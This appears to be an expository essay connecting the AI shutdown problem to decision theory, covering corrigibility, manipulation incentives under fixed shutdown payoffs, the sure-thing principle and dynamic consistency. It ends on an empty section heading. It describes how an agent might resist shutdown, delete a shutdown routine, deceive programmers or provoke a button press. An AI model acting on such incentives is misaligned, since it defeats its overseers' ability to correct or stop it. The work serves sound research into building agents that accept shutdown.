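# Dynamic consistency after learning, and what it means for AI agents that accept shutdown and correction

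## The shutdown problem and what it means to value something conditionally

Corrigibility is an AI agent's disposition to tolerate or assist its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term along with a small test case called the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when its developers press a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise does its job well. The problem belongs to decision theory (the study of how to choose when you are unsure what will happen) as much as to engineering, because the agent has to plan before it knows whether anyone will press the button and act after it finds out. Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if the plan it prefers before learning something is still the plan it prefers afterwards. Several designs for agents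 that accept shutdown depend on whether the agent is dynamically consistent.

The 2015 definition of corrigibility has four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as the button if they break, or at least tells someone. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses a narrower property, "shutdownability", which leaves out the requirements about repairs and subsystems. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that the original definition is partly about intentions, which are hard to test for, since it forbids *attempts* to manipulate. Their replacement covers only behaviour. It requires that the agent shuts down whenever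 a human asks, that it makes sure the human asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and that stopping it never does harm.

### Why an agent would resist

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a probability function represents how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory as an instruction to choose the act with the highest expected utility. An agent that does this is an expected-utility maximizer.

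Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article on the shutdown problem, gives the example of a utility function that counts paperclips. If someone switches off such an agent with this utility function, there will be fewer paperclips. So if the agent understands this and can make a switch-off less likely, it will do so, even without a survival instinct. As Thornley notes, talk of what the agent "wants" can be shorthand for how it acts. Adding a shutdown routine to the agent's code without changing its goal doesn't help, because an agent that can edit its own code and correctly predicts how the routine would affect the paperclip count has a reason to delete the routine.

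Penalizing an agent for resisting shutdown, or rewarding it for complying, can give it a reason to manipulate the shutdown requests. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, illustrates this with a grid of tiles. An agent heading for a target tile has to cross a tile that may set off a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. Without a penalty or reward, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer penalizes refusals, the best route is to detour and disable the requests first. If the designer rewards acceptance, the best route loops back over the tile to set off extra requests. The designer could also penalize the detour on a small grid, but nobody can list every way of blocking a signal in a richer setting. Soares and colleagues add that penalties leave the underlying incentive in place. The agent still gains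 by misleading its programmers, so it looks for a way to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if you expect the search to fail.

How far "by default" goes is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that although staying switched on helps with a wide range of single goals, an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences. We can't infer what it will do on balance without assumptions about which goals it has and how much each one counts. Thorstad adds that an agent may take a shutdown request as evidence and become more confident that carrying on would end badly, which is the idea behind a model called the off-switch game. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the general idea that power is useful for most goals, but also contains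 a proof that no such all-purpose goal ranks every option an agent might face, so in many situations the idea can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

These objections seem right about how much one can predict about agents whose goals nobody has specified, but they matter less for a designer who is choosing the goals. If an agent maximizes a utility function that makes more expected utility available when it keeps running than when it stops, it will give up something to keep running. The designer needs a utility function without this feature, and writing one down is surprisingly hard.

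### A model in three steps

Soares and colleagues strip the situation down to three steps.

1. The agent takes a first action, from a finite list.
2. The programmers press the button or they don't, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second action, again from a finite list. Some of the actions on this list count as shutting down.

The agent assigns probabilities to what it will observe after each possible first action. These probabilities can differ between first actions, which is how the model represents manipulation. For example, deceiving the programmers or blocking the button is a first action that makes a press less likely. The agent works backwards, first finding the second action with the highest utility for each combination of first action and observation. It then takes the first action with the highest expected utility, given those second actions.

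The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal utility function, UN, is their first attempt at writing down what they want from the agent. It may contain mistakes, which is why there is a button. The shutdown utility function, US, is what they want the agent to maximize after a press. Soares and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to take US as given. If the agent is halfway through putting up a building, should it let go of the heavy machinery at once, with people standing nearby? They set that difficulty aside and ask how to combine UN and US into one function, U, that meets five desiderata:

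1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring a press about in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes UN.

They knew of no function that met all five. Researchers, including Hudson, have continued to propose solutions. But *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for inserting shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents, still says that there are theoretical reasons to expect the problem to be hard.

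### Before learning and after learning

The agent's behavior in this model depends on how it evaluates two cases, press and no press, when it doesn't know which one it is in.

An event is something that is true in some possibilities and false in others. A partition is a list of events of which exactly one is true, and "press, no press" is a simple example. The conditional probability of A given E, written p(A | E), is the probability that A and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. The conditional expected utility of an act given E is its expected utility calculated with probabilities conditional on E. It is the value of the act on the supposition that E is true.

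Suppose an agent's default act is a job that may go well or badly. The button is pressed with probability 0.5, and the job independently goes well with probability 0.5, so each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. If there is no press, UN is 20 when the job goes well and 0 when it goes badly. Given no press, each result has probability 0.5, so the conditional expected utility of the default act is 10.

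Conditional expected utilities over a partition add up to the plain one. For an act a,

E[U; a] = p(press; a) × E[U | press; a] + p(no press; a) × E[U | no press; a].

In words, take what the act is worth in each case, weight it by how likely the act makes that case, and add.

So far, we have considered the agent only before it learns which case it is in. The usual view is that it should update on what it learns by conditionalization. If E is everything the agent has learned, its new probability for any A should be its old p(A | E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this procedure as zeroing and rescaling. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. If the agent in the example learns that there was no press, both press possibilities go to zero and the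 other two each rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The job is now worth 10 to it unconditionally, the same value it had before on the supposition of no press.

The match requires the agent to update by conditionalization. *Conditionalization*, an entry for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, describes this rule as a norm relating an agent's probabilities at different times, motivated by the thought that learning should reflect past suppositions. The definition of conditional probability constrains the agent only at a single time, so it does not make the agent update that way. The agent must also keep the same utility function throughout and learn only E. If it sees the button go unpressed and also notices that the job is going badly, then "given no press" was the wrong supposition to consult.

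Preferences can be conditional too. Thorstad has a dog that would rather eat the thing it has found than not eat it, but that prefers to drop it when asked. These preferences are consistent because the second is conditional on the owner's request. A corrigible agent would similarly prefer to carry on with its job but, given that its shutdown button has been pressed, prefer to shut down. Those two preferences don't settle how the agent compares being asked with not being asked, so a dog that always drops things on request might still deliberately eat where it can't hear its owner.

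### Why a fixed payoff for shutting down fails

The straightforward way to combine the two functions is to let U equal UN if there is no press and US if there is one. Let US assign a fixed value to shutting down and some lower value to anything else. Any such values satisfy the first desideratum, because after a press the agent gets more utility from shutting down.

The amounts in US matter because US is one half of a larger function, so the agent compares the value of shutting down under US with the value it can get under UN in the other case. Adding 20 to every value of US, or doubling every value, can therefore change what the agent prefers. If US were the whole utility function, neither change would affect how it ranks gambles, as is true of any utility function taken alone.

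The default act is still worth 10 if the button isn't pressed, and the chance of a press under it is still 0.5. The agent can now also choose a manipulative act, which changes the chance of a press but wastes some effort, so it is worth only 9 if the button isn't pressed.

| Payoff for shutting down | Default act | Manipulative act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | press chance lowered to 0.1: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 |
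| 20 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 | press chance raised to 0.9: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 |

The agent gives up a unit of UN to keep people away from the button when the payoff is 0, and to get the button pressed when the payoff is 20.

Soares and colleagues prove that neither result is an accident of the numbers. Their first theorem considers any act that costs something by the lights of UN and makes a press less likely. There is always some threshold such that, if the payoff for shutting down is below it, the agent prefers that act to the default. The second theorem is the mirror image: for any costly act that makes a press more likely, there is a threshold above which the agent prefers it. The second failure may sound harmless, since an agent that is keen on shutdown does at least shut down. But suppose it can't reach the button itself. With a high enough payoff it could gain by doing deliberate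 harm, so as to frighten its programmers into pressing. (Not every act of this shape is manipulation, as the authors say. An agent might take extra trouble to make a subagent safe, and so reassure the programmers.)

The thresholds in the example follow from four numbers. The manipulative act is worth 9, the loss from manipulating is 1, the default chance of no press is 0.5, and the manipulative act shifts the chance of a press by 0.4. Multiplying the loss by the default chance of no press and dividing by the shift gives 1.25. The agent gains by preventing a press if the payoff is below 9 − 1.25 = 7.75, and by causing one if the payoff is above 9 + 1.25 = 10.25. Between those figures, the agent takes the default act, as its designers hoped.

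So a fixed payoff can work if the designer sets it within the safe range, but that range narrows as the agent gives up less by manipulating people. If the manipulative act is worth 9.9 instead of 9, the safe range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025, and if the agent gives up nothing, the only safe payoff is 10. An agent that is good at influencing people presumably gives up little by doing so. Building an agent that merely isn't an expected-utility maximizer doesn't avoid the problem either, since Thornley proves related theorems for a wider class of agents.

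For their simplest case, Soares and colleagues name a payoff that removes both incentives. It equals the most utility the agent can get if there is no press, which here is 10. The agent then expects the same utility in both cases and has no reason to try to bring about either. But the designers have to know that number when they build the agent, and Arbital objects that they can't foresee the best policy the agent will find. The required payoff can also change later. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent between running and shutdown and then wins the lottery. It can now do far more for UN by staying on, so the old payoff no longer matches what it can get without a press.

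The same thing happens to the agent with the job. Suppose the payoff for shutting down is 10, and the agent learns that the job will go well while it can still act and before anyone presses the button. Carrying on is now worth 20. The default act has an expected utility of 15, and giving up one unit of utility to cut the press chance to 0.1 raises this to 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 10 = 18.1. If the agent learns instead that the job will go badly, carrying on is worth 0, and the agent gains by getting itself shut down. Before it learned anything, neither kind of manipulation would have increased its expected utility. One could try to adjust the payoff as the agent learns, adding a compensation term that makes up the difference between carrying on and shutting down, but the term has to be right at every stage of what the agent learns, and the agent can anticipate the adjustments.

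## The sure-thing principle

An agent that doesn't know whether anyone will press its button can reason by cases. If it would prefer the same option whether or not someone presses the button, it chooses that option. Leonard Savage called this the sure-thing principle in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which derived expected utility theory from a short list of postulates about preferences.

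Savage's example is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects whether it is a good buy. He would buy it if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew that the Democrat was. So he should buy it without waiting to find out who wins. Savage knew of hardly any other principle of choice outside logic that people accept so readily.

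### From the businessman to P2

Savage still didn't adopt the principle as a postulate. *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* (Liu, 2017) explains that the problem was the word "knew", which would have required further postulates about knowledge and possibility. Savage instead wrote a postulate, P2, that mentions only preferences between acts.

In Savage's theory, a state is one way the world might be, a consequence is what the agent ends up with, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. Suppose two acts have the same consequences outside some event E. P2 requires that the agent's ranking of them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are.

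| Act | If E | If not E |
|---|---|---|
| f | a | c |
| g | b | c |
| f′ | a | d |
| g′ | b | d |

The only change between the top pair and the bottom pair is that d has replaced c, so an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. To put this in symbols, let fEh be the act with the consequences of f if E is true and those of h if it isn't, and let ≽ mean "is at least as good as". Then for any acts f, g, h and h′ and any event E,

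fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

Expected-utility maximizers satisfy P2 because the shared consequences add the same amount to the expected utility of both acts, and the amounts cancel.

Savage could now define conditional preference without mentioning knowledge. Act f is at least as good as g given E if fEh ≽ gEh for every h. To find out whether the businessman prefers to buy given a Republican win, you offer him two contracts. Under one, he buys the property if the Republican wins, and under the other, he doesn't. Both commit him to the same action if the Democrat wins, and P2 guarantees that his choice between the contracts doesn't depend on what that action is. His choice shows only what he prefers before the election. Concluding that he will have the same preference after hearing the result requires a further assumption, dynamic consistency.

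### Where the informal principle and P2 come apart

Using conditional preference, we can state the informal principle in Savage's terms: if f is at least as good as g given E and given not-E, then f is at least as good as g. Liu argues that P2 is strictly stronger than this. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) proves that P2 is equivalent to a principle of reasoning by cases. Both results are correct, because they rest on different ways of checking a case.

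Liu requires f to do at least as well as g on E whatever happens outside E. The informal principle then follows in two steps. Replacing f's consequences on E with those of g gives an act no better than f. Replacing the consequences on not-E as well gives g, which is no better than the intermediate act. The argument uses only transitivity (if x is at least as good as y and y as z, then x is at least as good as z), so agents can satisfy the informal principle in this form while violating P2.

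Liu's example of such an agent has two possible consequences, a and b. The agent prefers a for certain to "b if E, a otherwise". It also prefers b for certain to "a if E, b otherwise". The consequence it wants if E is true depends on what it gets if E is false, which violates P2. But the agent has no conditional preference between a and b given E, so the informal principle never applies to it.

Baccelli and Hartmann use one fixed act h to compare f and g in each case. If fEh ≽ gEh, and the same holds with not-E in place of E, then f ≽ g. This condition is easier to meet, so the principle applies more often, and Liu's agent violates it. When the fixed act is a for certain, the agent prefers a to b on E, and "a if E, b otherwise" is identical to b for certain on not-E. The principle therefore implies that "a if E, b otherwise" is at least as good as b for certain, but the agent doesn't rank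 them that way. So P2 amounts to reasoning by cases plus the assumption that checking each case with one fixed act is enough.

Savage also used the businessman to motivate another postulate, P3, under which an agent that prefers one consequence to another does so given any event it takes seriously. Baccelli and Hartmann point out that P2 and P3 are logically independent. An agent whose utilities vary with the state can satisfy P2 and violate P3. An agent that wants to carry on if nobody presses the button and to shut down if somebody does has utilities that vary in this way, unless the description of each consequence includes whether the button was pressed. Combining UN with US is therefore compatible with P2.

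According to Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (2005) showed that the cases must also form a partition for the principle to be valid, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Their paper, *Conditioning and the Sure-Thing Principle*, uses an analysis of conditional probability to resolve a puzzle about the principle. Suppose three candidates, left, centre and right, are equally likely to win. Buying the property gains 3 if the centre candidate wins and loses 2 otherwise. If the businessman learns only that the left candidate lost, the expected value of buying is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, and it is the same if he learns only that the right candidate lost. At least one of these candidates must lose, and he would buy on learning that either did. Yet before he learns anything, the expected value of buying is (3 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. The two cases overlap when the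 centre candidate wins, so reasoning by cases counts the only good result twice.

### Indifference in every case and indifference overall

If an agent is indifferent between two acts in every case, it must be indifferent between them overall. This follows from applying the principle once in each direction. The reverse doesn't hold, since a preference in one case can offset the opposite preference in another and leave the agent indifferent overall.

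This matters to a designer. Suppose the agent whose job is worth 20 or 0, and which receives 10 for shutting down, can lower the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 without reducing its payoffs.

| Act | Job will go well | Job will go badly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Make a press less likely | 19 | 1 | 10 |

The two preferences cancel out, so a designer who checked only the last column would think the agent had no interest in the button.

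### A hundred tickets

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices in which many people's preferences violate P2. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the number.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
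| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because the chances of winning are about the same and the prize is much bigger. Let E be the event that the ticket is between 1 and 11. If E occurs, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. If E does not occur, A and B both pay $1 million, and C and D both pay nothing. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. People who choose A and D let tickets 12 to 100 affect their ranking, although those tickets pay the same for both options in each choice.

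No assignment of utilities makes these choices maximize expected utility. Preferring A to B requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and preferring D to C requires it to be less than that same sum.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, argues that people who violate the sure-thing principle may be rational. She gives an agent an attitude to risk, represented by a function r, as well as utilities and probabilities. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious agent, Rhoda, has r(p) = p², so she gives extra weight to what happens in the worse states.

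Suppose the three prizes have utilities of 0, 100 and 200 for Rhoda. A is worth 100 to her, and B is worth 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = 99.01. C is worth 0.11² × 100 = 1.21, and D is worth 0.10² × 200 = 2. She therefore chooses A over B and D over C. Turning ticket 1 into a losing ticket reduces the weight on winning by 0.0199 when it lowers her chance of winning from 1 to 0.99, but only by 0.0021 when it lowers that chance from 0.11 to 0.10.

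A defender of expected utility might object that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than merely winning nothing, and that the table leaves this out. If these are different outcomes, nobody has violated P2. Buchak replies that if theorists can divide outcomes as finely as they like and assign them any utilities, they can also attribute any probabilities to the agent. She concedes that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has found a rule for dividing outcomes that avoids this problem. But under his rule, subtracting a constant from all of Rhoda's original utilities, which should make no difference, can change how she ranks the new outcomes.

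### What it costs to give the principle up

Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objects that preferences like Rhoda's lead to bad decisions in a series of choices. Suppose that before choosing between A and B, Rhoda can find out for free whether the ticket is between 1 and 11, and that she gets a bonus worth 0.5 for doing so. If the ticket is in that range, A is worth 100.5 to her and B about 165.8, including the bonus, so she would take B. If it isn't, both options pay the same. She can foresee this, so to her the offer amounts to B plus the bonus, which is worth 99.51. She turns it down and takes A, worth 100. Accepting the offer and then choosing A would have left her 0.5 better off whatever the ticket.

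Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan if another available plan is sure to turn out better, but denies that the better plan was available to Rhoda. Rhoda is a sophisticated chooser, who treats her later choice as fixed by her later preferences, so she can never choose "accept, then take A". Briggs answers that the plan is available because Rhoda can perform each step, even if she can't choose the whole plan at any one moment. Buchak thinks whether it is available depends on what an agent is. If Rhoda is a series of selves who each choose separately, they are like two players in a game who both do their best and get a result that neither likes. If she is one agent extended over time, she should choose resolutely, which means accepting the offer and sticking to A.

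Buchak's reply may well show that Rhoda isn't irrational, but a sophisticated Rhoda still loses the 0.5. People who build an agent care whether it will turn down free information, and the agent turns it down on either account of what "available" means. Resolute choice avoids the loss, as long as the agent can reliably carry out a plan it no longer prefers.

Doody points out in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* that Rhoda also has trouble breaking ties. She values a guaranteed 50 the same as an even chance of 200 or nothing, because 0.5² × 200 = 50. If she lets a fair coin decide between them, she faces a quarter chance of 200, a half chance of 50 and a quarter chance of nothing, which is worth only 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 150 = 37.5 to her. She would therefore rather take either option outright than flip the coin, even though the coin can only give her an option she values at 50.

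### Events that the agent can influence

Even an expected-utility maximizer shouldn't always reason by cases. *The Sure Thing Principle* (Jeffrey, 1983) changes Savage's example so that the election is for mayor and buying the property improves the Democrat's chances. The businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city. Say buying raises his utility by 1 whoever wins, a Democratic win lowers it by 10, and buying raises the probability of a Democratic win from 0.4 to 0.6. Buying is better by 1 in each case, but its expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−9) = −5, which is worse than 0.4 × (−10) = −4 for not buying.

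Briggs (2014) gives a more familiar version in *Lecture 3*. A student reasons that she will either pass or fail next week's exam, and that either way she would enjoy a festival more than studying, so she should go to the festival. Briggs calls this reasoning a fatalist fallacy because studying affects whether she passes.

Jeffrey responded by restricting the principle to cases where states are independent of acts. Savage's formal theory assumes this independence, because it gives each event the same probability for every act. Pearl considers Jeffrey's restriction too broad if it rules out every statistical association between act and event. He requires only that the event be equally probable whichever act the agent *performs*, so an association that the act doesn't cause doesn't prevent the principle from applying. Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined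 data, shows the difference. Here are made-up figures for a drug.

| Group | Men who recovered | Women who recovered | Everyone who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Didn't take it | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Suppose men who took a drug recovered less often than men who didn't, and the same was true of women. Overall, people who took it still recovered more often, because most of them were men, and men recovered more often than women with or without the drug. Sex is associated with taking the drug in these data, but taking it won't change your sex. If people of the same sex who did and didn't take it don't differ in some other way that affects recovery, you can reason by cases and refuse the drug.

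The statistician Colin Blyth devised a game in which you bet on the data. You choose whether to draw people at random until you get one who took the drug or until you get one who didn't, and you bet that this person recovered. Whether the person is a man or a woman, you would rather have drawn someone who didn't take the drug. But you should draw someone who took it, because you then win 60% of the time instead of 40%. Your choice changes the chance that you draw a man from 20% to 80%, so sex is not an act-independent event in this game.

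Pearl's restriction works because, if each case is as likely under one act as under the other, the act that does better in every case has the higher expected utility overall. Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, likewise hold that the principle isn't a truth of logic, and derive it in causal settings from coherence and a condition of causal independence.

Whether the button is pressed often depends on what the agent does. When shutting down was worth nothing to the agent with the job, it preferred the manipulative act because that made a press less likely, even though the act was no better with a press or without one.

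### Predictable agents and stable advice

Sometimes an act is evidence about a state that it can't influence. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, imagines a time traveller trying to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to burn it, and the traveller can stop only one. History books record that the library burned, so whichever general the traveller stops, the other must have had the orders.

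Orthodox causal decision theory evaluates acts by their effects, using the probabilities the agent has while deliberating. It ranks stopping the left general higher if the traveller expects to stop the right one, but reverses that ranking once the traveller leans left. Gallow calls a theory stable if its ranking of acts depends only on how good each act is in each state and how likely each state is given each act. Such a ranking doesn't change as the agent makes up its mind. Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory satisfies a causal version of the sure-thing principle.

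The proof is easier to follow with an example. A prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes, A and B. With probability 0.1 it is in A, whichever box you choose. Otherwise a perfect predictor has put it in the box you don't choose. A is better in the first case. In the second, the boxes are symmetrical, so the two choices are equally rational. Your choice has no causal influence on which case you are in, so by the sure-thing principle A is the more rational choice overall.

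Now consider the expected contents of each box given each choice.

| Box | If you choose A | If you choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value in A | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected value in B | 0.9 | 0 |

Gallow assumes that a risk-neutral agent treats an uncertain amount like a certain amount with the same expected value. Given this assumption, only these four numbers matter under a stable theory. The sure-thing principle also implies that adding a state in which both boxes pay the same can't change the ranking. Such a state can be more likely given one choice than given the other, even though neither choice causes it, so adding or removing it can rescale one column without changing the other. We can therefore subtract 0.1 from both numbers in the "choose A" column and divide by 0.8 without affecting which choice is rational. The column becomes 0 and 1, the mirror image of the other column. This makes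 the boxes symmetrical, so A and B must be equally rational, which contradicts the earlier result.

Besides risk neutrality, the proof assumes that a stable theory ranks all the options and that an option is irrational if everything it could yield is worth less than some fixed value and everything the alternatives could yield is worth more. These assumptions are modest, and rejecting one looks less attractive than giving up stability or the principle. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good its outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs it. This theory is stable, so the result applies to it. Orthodox causal decision theory keeps the principle, but once an agent settles on an act, the theory may no longer recommend it.

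## Dynamic consistency and the theorems that tie it to the sure-thing principle

Savage's businessman is dynamically consistent if what he prefers before the election, supposing the Republican wins, is also what he prefers once the Republican has won. Expected-utility maximizers who conditionalize are dynamically consistent. Several theorems show that a dynamically consistent agent must also satisfy P2, provided it ignores outcomes that can no longer happen.

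Suppose an agent will learn which event in a partition E₁, …, Eₙ is true. A plan specifies what the agent will do after learning each event, so it assigns a consequence to every state, as Savage's acts do. Let f ≽ g mean that the agent considers plan f at least as good as g before learning, and f ≽ᵢ g that it does so after learning Eᵢ. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, defines dynamic consistency by two conditions:

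1. If f ≽ᵢ g for every i, then f ≽ g.
2. If the agent also strictly prefers f to g after learning at least one of the events, then it strictly prefers f to g before learning.

These conditions look like the informal sure-thing principle, but they relate the agent's preferences at different times. The sure-thing principle and P2 concern only its preferences before it learns anything.

The theorems also need consequentialism, which here means that the agent's ranking after learning Eᵢ depends only on what each plan yields in Eᵢ. If two plans have the same consequences there, the agent is indifferent between them, whatever they would have yielded otherwise. (In ethics the word has a different meaning, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong.)

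### Changing tastes, impatience and self-modification

An agent can be dynamically consistent even though its aims depend on what it learns. Suppose an agent's utility function equals UN if nobody presses the button and US if somebody does. It shuts down after a press, as it always planned to. A second agent maximizes UN alone until a press, when its programmers replace UN with US. It also shuts down after a press, but before the press it preferred to carry on even if the button was pressed, so its earlier and later preferences conflict.

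Constant tastes don't guarantee dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi's axiom of "stable tastes" requires only that the agent always rank prizes the same way. An agent can satisfy it and still change its mind about gambles on those prizes.

Plans can also change just because time passes. The economist Robert Strotz studied this problem in the 1950s. Suppose an agent values money by dividing the amount by one plus the delay in weeks. Offered $100 now or $150 next week, it takes the $100, because the $150 is worth only 75 to it. Ten weeks earlier it would have preferred the $150, since 150/12 is 12.5 and 100/11 is about 9.1. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and LessWrong's reference article on updateless decision theory mentions it as an explanation of why people keep snoozing their alarms. Exponential discounting, which multiplies the value by the same factor for each week of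 delay, avoids the conflict.

According to the same article, dynamically inconsistent AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves, which is risky. An agent that expects to abandon its plan can gain by making itself stick to it. A dynamically consistent agent has no need to protect its plan from what it will learn, but the plan may itself include modifying its code or stopping its programmers from doing so.

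### Why expected-utility maximizers keep to their plans

As in the case of press and no press, a plan's expected utility is the sum, over all the events, of each event's probability times the plan's conditional expected utility given that event. If the agent conditionalizes and keeps the same utility function, this conditional expected utility is also what the plan is worth to the agent after it learns the event. So if the agent will value f at least as highly as g whatever it learns, each term in the sum for f is at least as large as the matching term for g, and f's total is at least as large as g's. If any term is strictly larger, f's total is strictly larger too. This proves both conditions, assuming that each event has a positive probability that doesn't depend on the plan.

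The sum also shows why the best plan before learning is still the best one afterwards. If another course of action were better after Eᵢ, the agent could have planned to take it in that case, changing only that part of the plan. One term would rise and the others would stay the same, so the original plan wouldn't have been the best. This argument assumes that what the agent does after one event doesn't affect what it gets if another event is true.

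Take the agent whose job is worth 20 if it goes well and 0 if it goes badly, with equal probability. Suppose the agent will learn which before starting, and can do a smaller task worth 6 instead. Its best plan is to do the job if it will go well and the smaller task if it won't, which is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 6 = 13. If the agent conditionalizes on bad news, it values the job at 0 and the smaller task at 6, so it follows the plan. But if it doesn't conditionalize, and still gives the job a probability of 0.4 of going well after bad news, it values the job at 8 and abandons the plan.

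Dynamic consistency doesn't prevent manipulation. The agent that got nothing for shutting down made a button press less likely, but it also planned to shut down if the button was pressed anyway, and would have done so. So an agent can have the right preferences after learning and keep to all its plans, and still interfere with the button.

### From dynamic consistency back to P2

The converse has a short proof. Suppose f and g have the same consequences outside E, and so do f′ and g′. On E, f′ agrees with f, and g′ agrees with g. The agent will learn whether E is true, and beforehand f ≽ g.

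1. After learning not-E, the agent is indifferent between f and g, by consequentialism.
2. After learning E, it must find f at least as good as g. If it preferred g, dynamic consistency would require it to prefer g beforehand as well.
3. By consequentialism, it must also find f′ at least as good as g′ after learning E, because on E these plans match f and g. After learning not-E, it is indifferent between f′ and g′.
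4. By dynamic consistency, f′ ≽ g′ beforehand.

The same argument runs from f′ and g′ back to f and g, which gives P2. Siniscalchi calls the result a folk theorem because versions of it go back to Savage. In his own version, an agent with complete and transitive preferences before learning is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies P2 and forms its later preferences in the way Savage defined conditional preference. The result covers only events that the agent might learn, so it establishes P2 for every event only if the agent could learn every event.

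A similar argument applies to lotteries with known probabilities. Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers lottery p to lottery q must also prefer a mixture of p and any third lottery r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, set out the argument with two decision trees. In one, the agent chooses between p and q. In the other, chance may give it r, and otherwise it chooses between p and q. Consequentialism requires the same choice in both trees. If the agent's choices in the trees also match its preferences over the resulting lotteries, it must prefer the mixture containing p.

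In 1988, Peter Hammond published a more general theorem about rules that pick at least one acceptable option at each decision point in every finite tree. Hammond requires first that a rule treat the rest of a tree as it would treat the same tree on its own, and second that the acceptable results depend only on which results are achievable, not on the tree's shape. He calls the second requirement consequentialism, but the condition of that name used here is closer to his first. Siniscalchi compares the second to dynamic consistency. Rules that meet both requirements amount to choosing by complete and transitive preferences that satisfy the independence axiom and a version of the sure-thing principle. Adding continuity gives expected utility, and some further assumptions give subjective probabilities for uncertain states.

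Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, reworks the theorem as a result about agents who avoid choices they can foresee regretting. Every chance branch must have positive probability, because otherwise the requirements would imply that no consequence is ever regrettable.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in an online discussion started by Grilo (2026), objects that the 1988 theorem in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour by complete preferences, not that the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options. That seems right about deliberation, but it matters less to designers who want to predict behaviour, since the theorem still restricts what the agent can do across all the decision trees it might face.

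In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (1993), Epstein and Le Breton replace Savage's sure-thing principle with dynamic consistency, keep his other axioms, and conclude that the agent must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Siniscalchi cites their theorem as a version that relaxes consequentialism, so an agent that keeps the other axioms can't avoid Bayesian updating just by taking account of outcomes that didn't happen.

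Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms about preferences given events. All of his probabilities come from the agent's preferences, whereas Hammond's trees include some chances with given probabilities. Ghirardato assumes consequentialism and, according to Siniscalchi, also reduction, which means that the agent cares which consequence a plan yields in each state but not when it finds out.

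Step 2 of the short proof used completeness to get from "not at least as good" to "worse". But agents with incomplete preferences can also be dynamically consistent. Suppose an agent has a set of probability functions and prefers one plan to another only if the first is better according to every function. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) reports another folk theorem, that such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it conditionalizes each function separately.

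### The Allais choices in two stages

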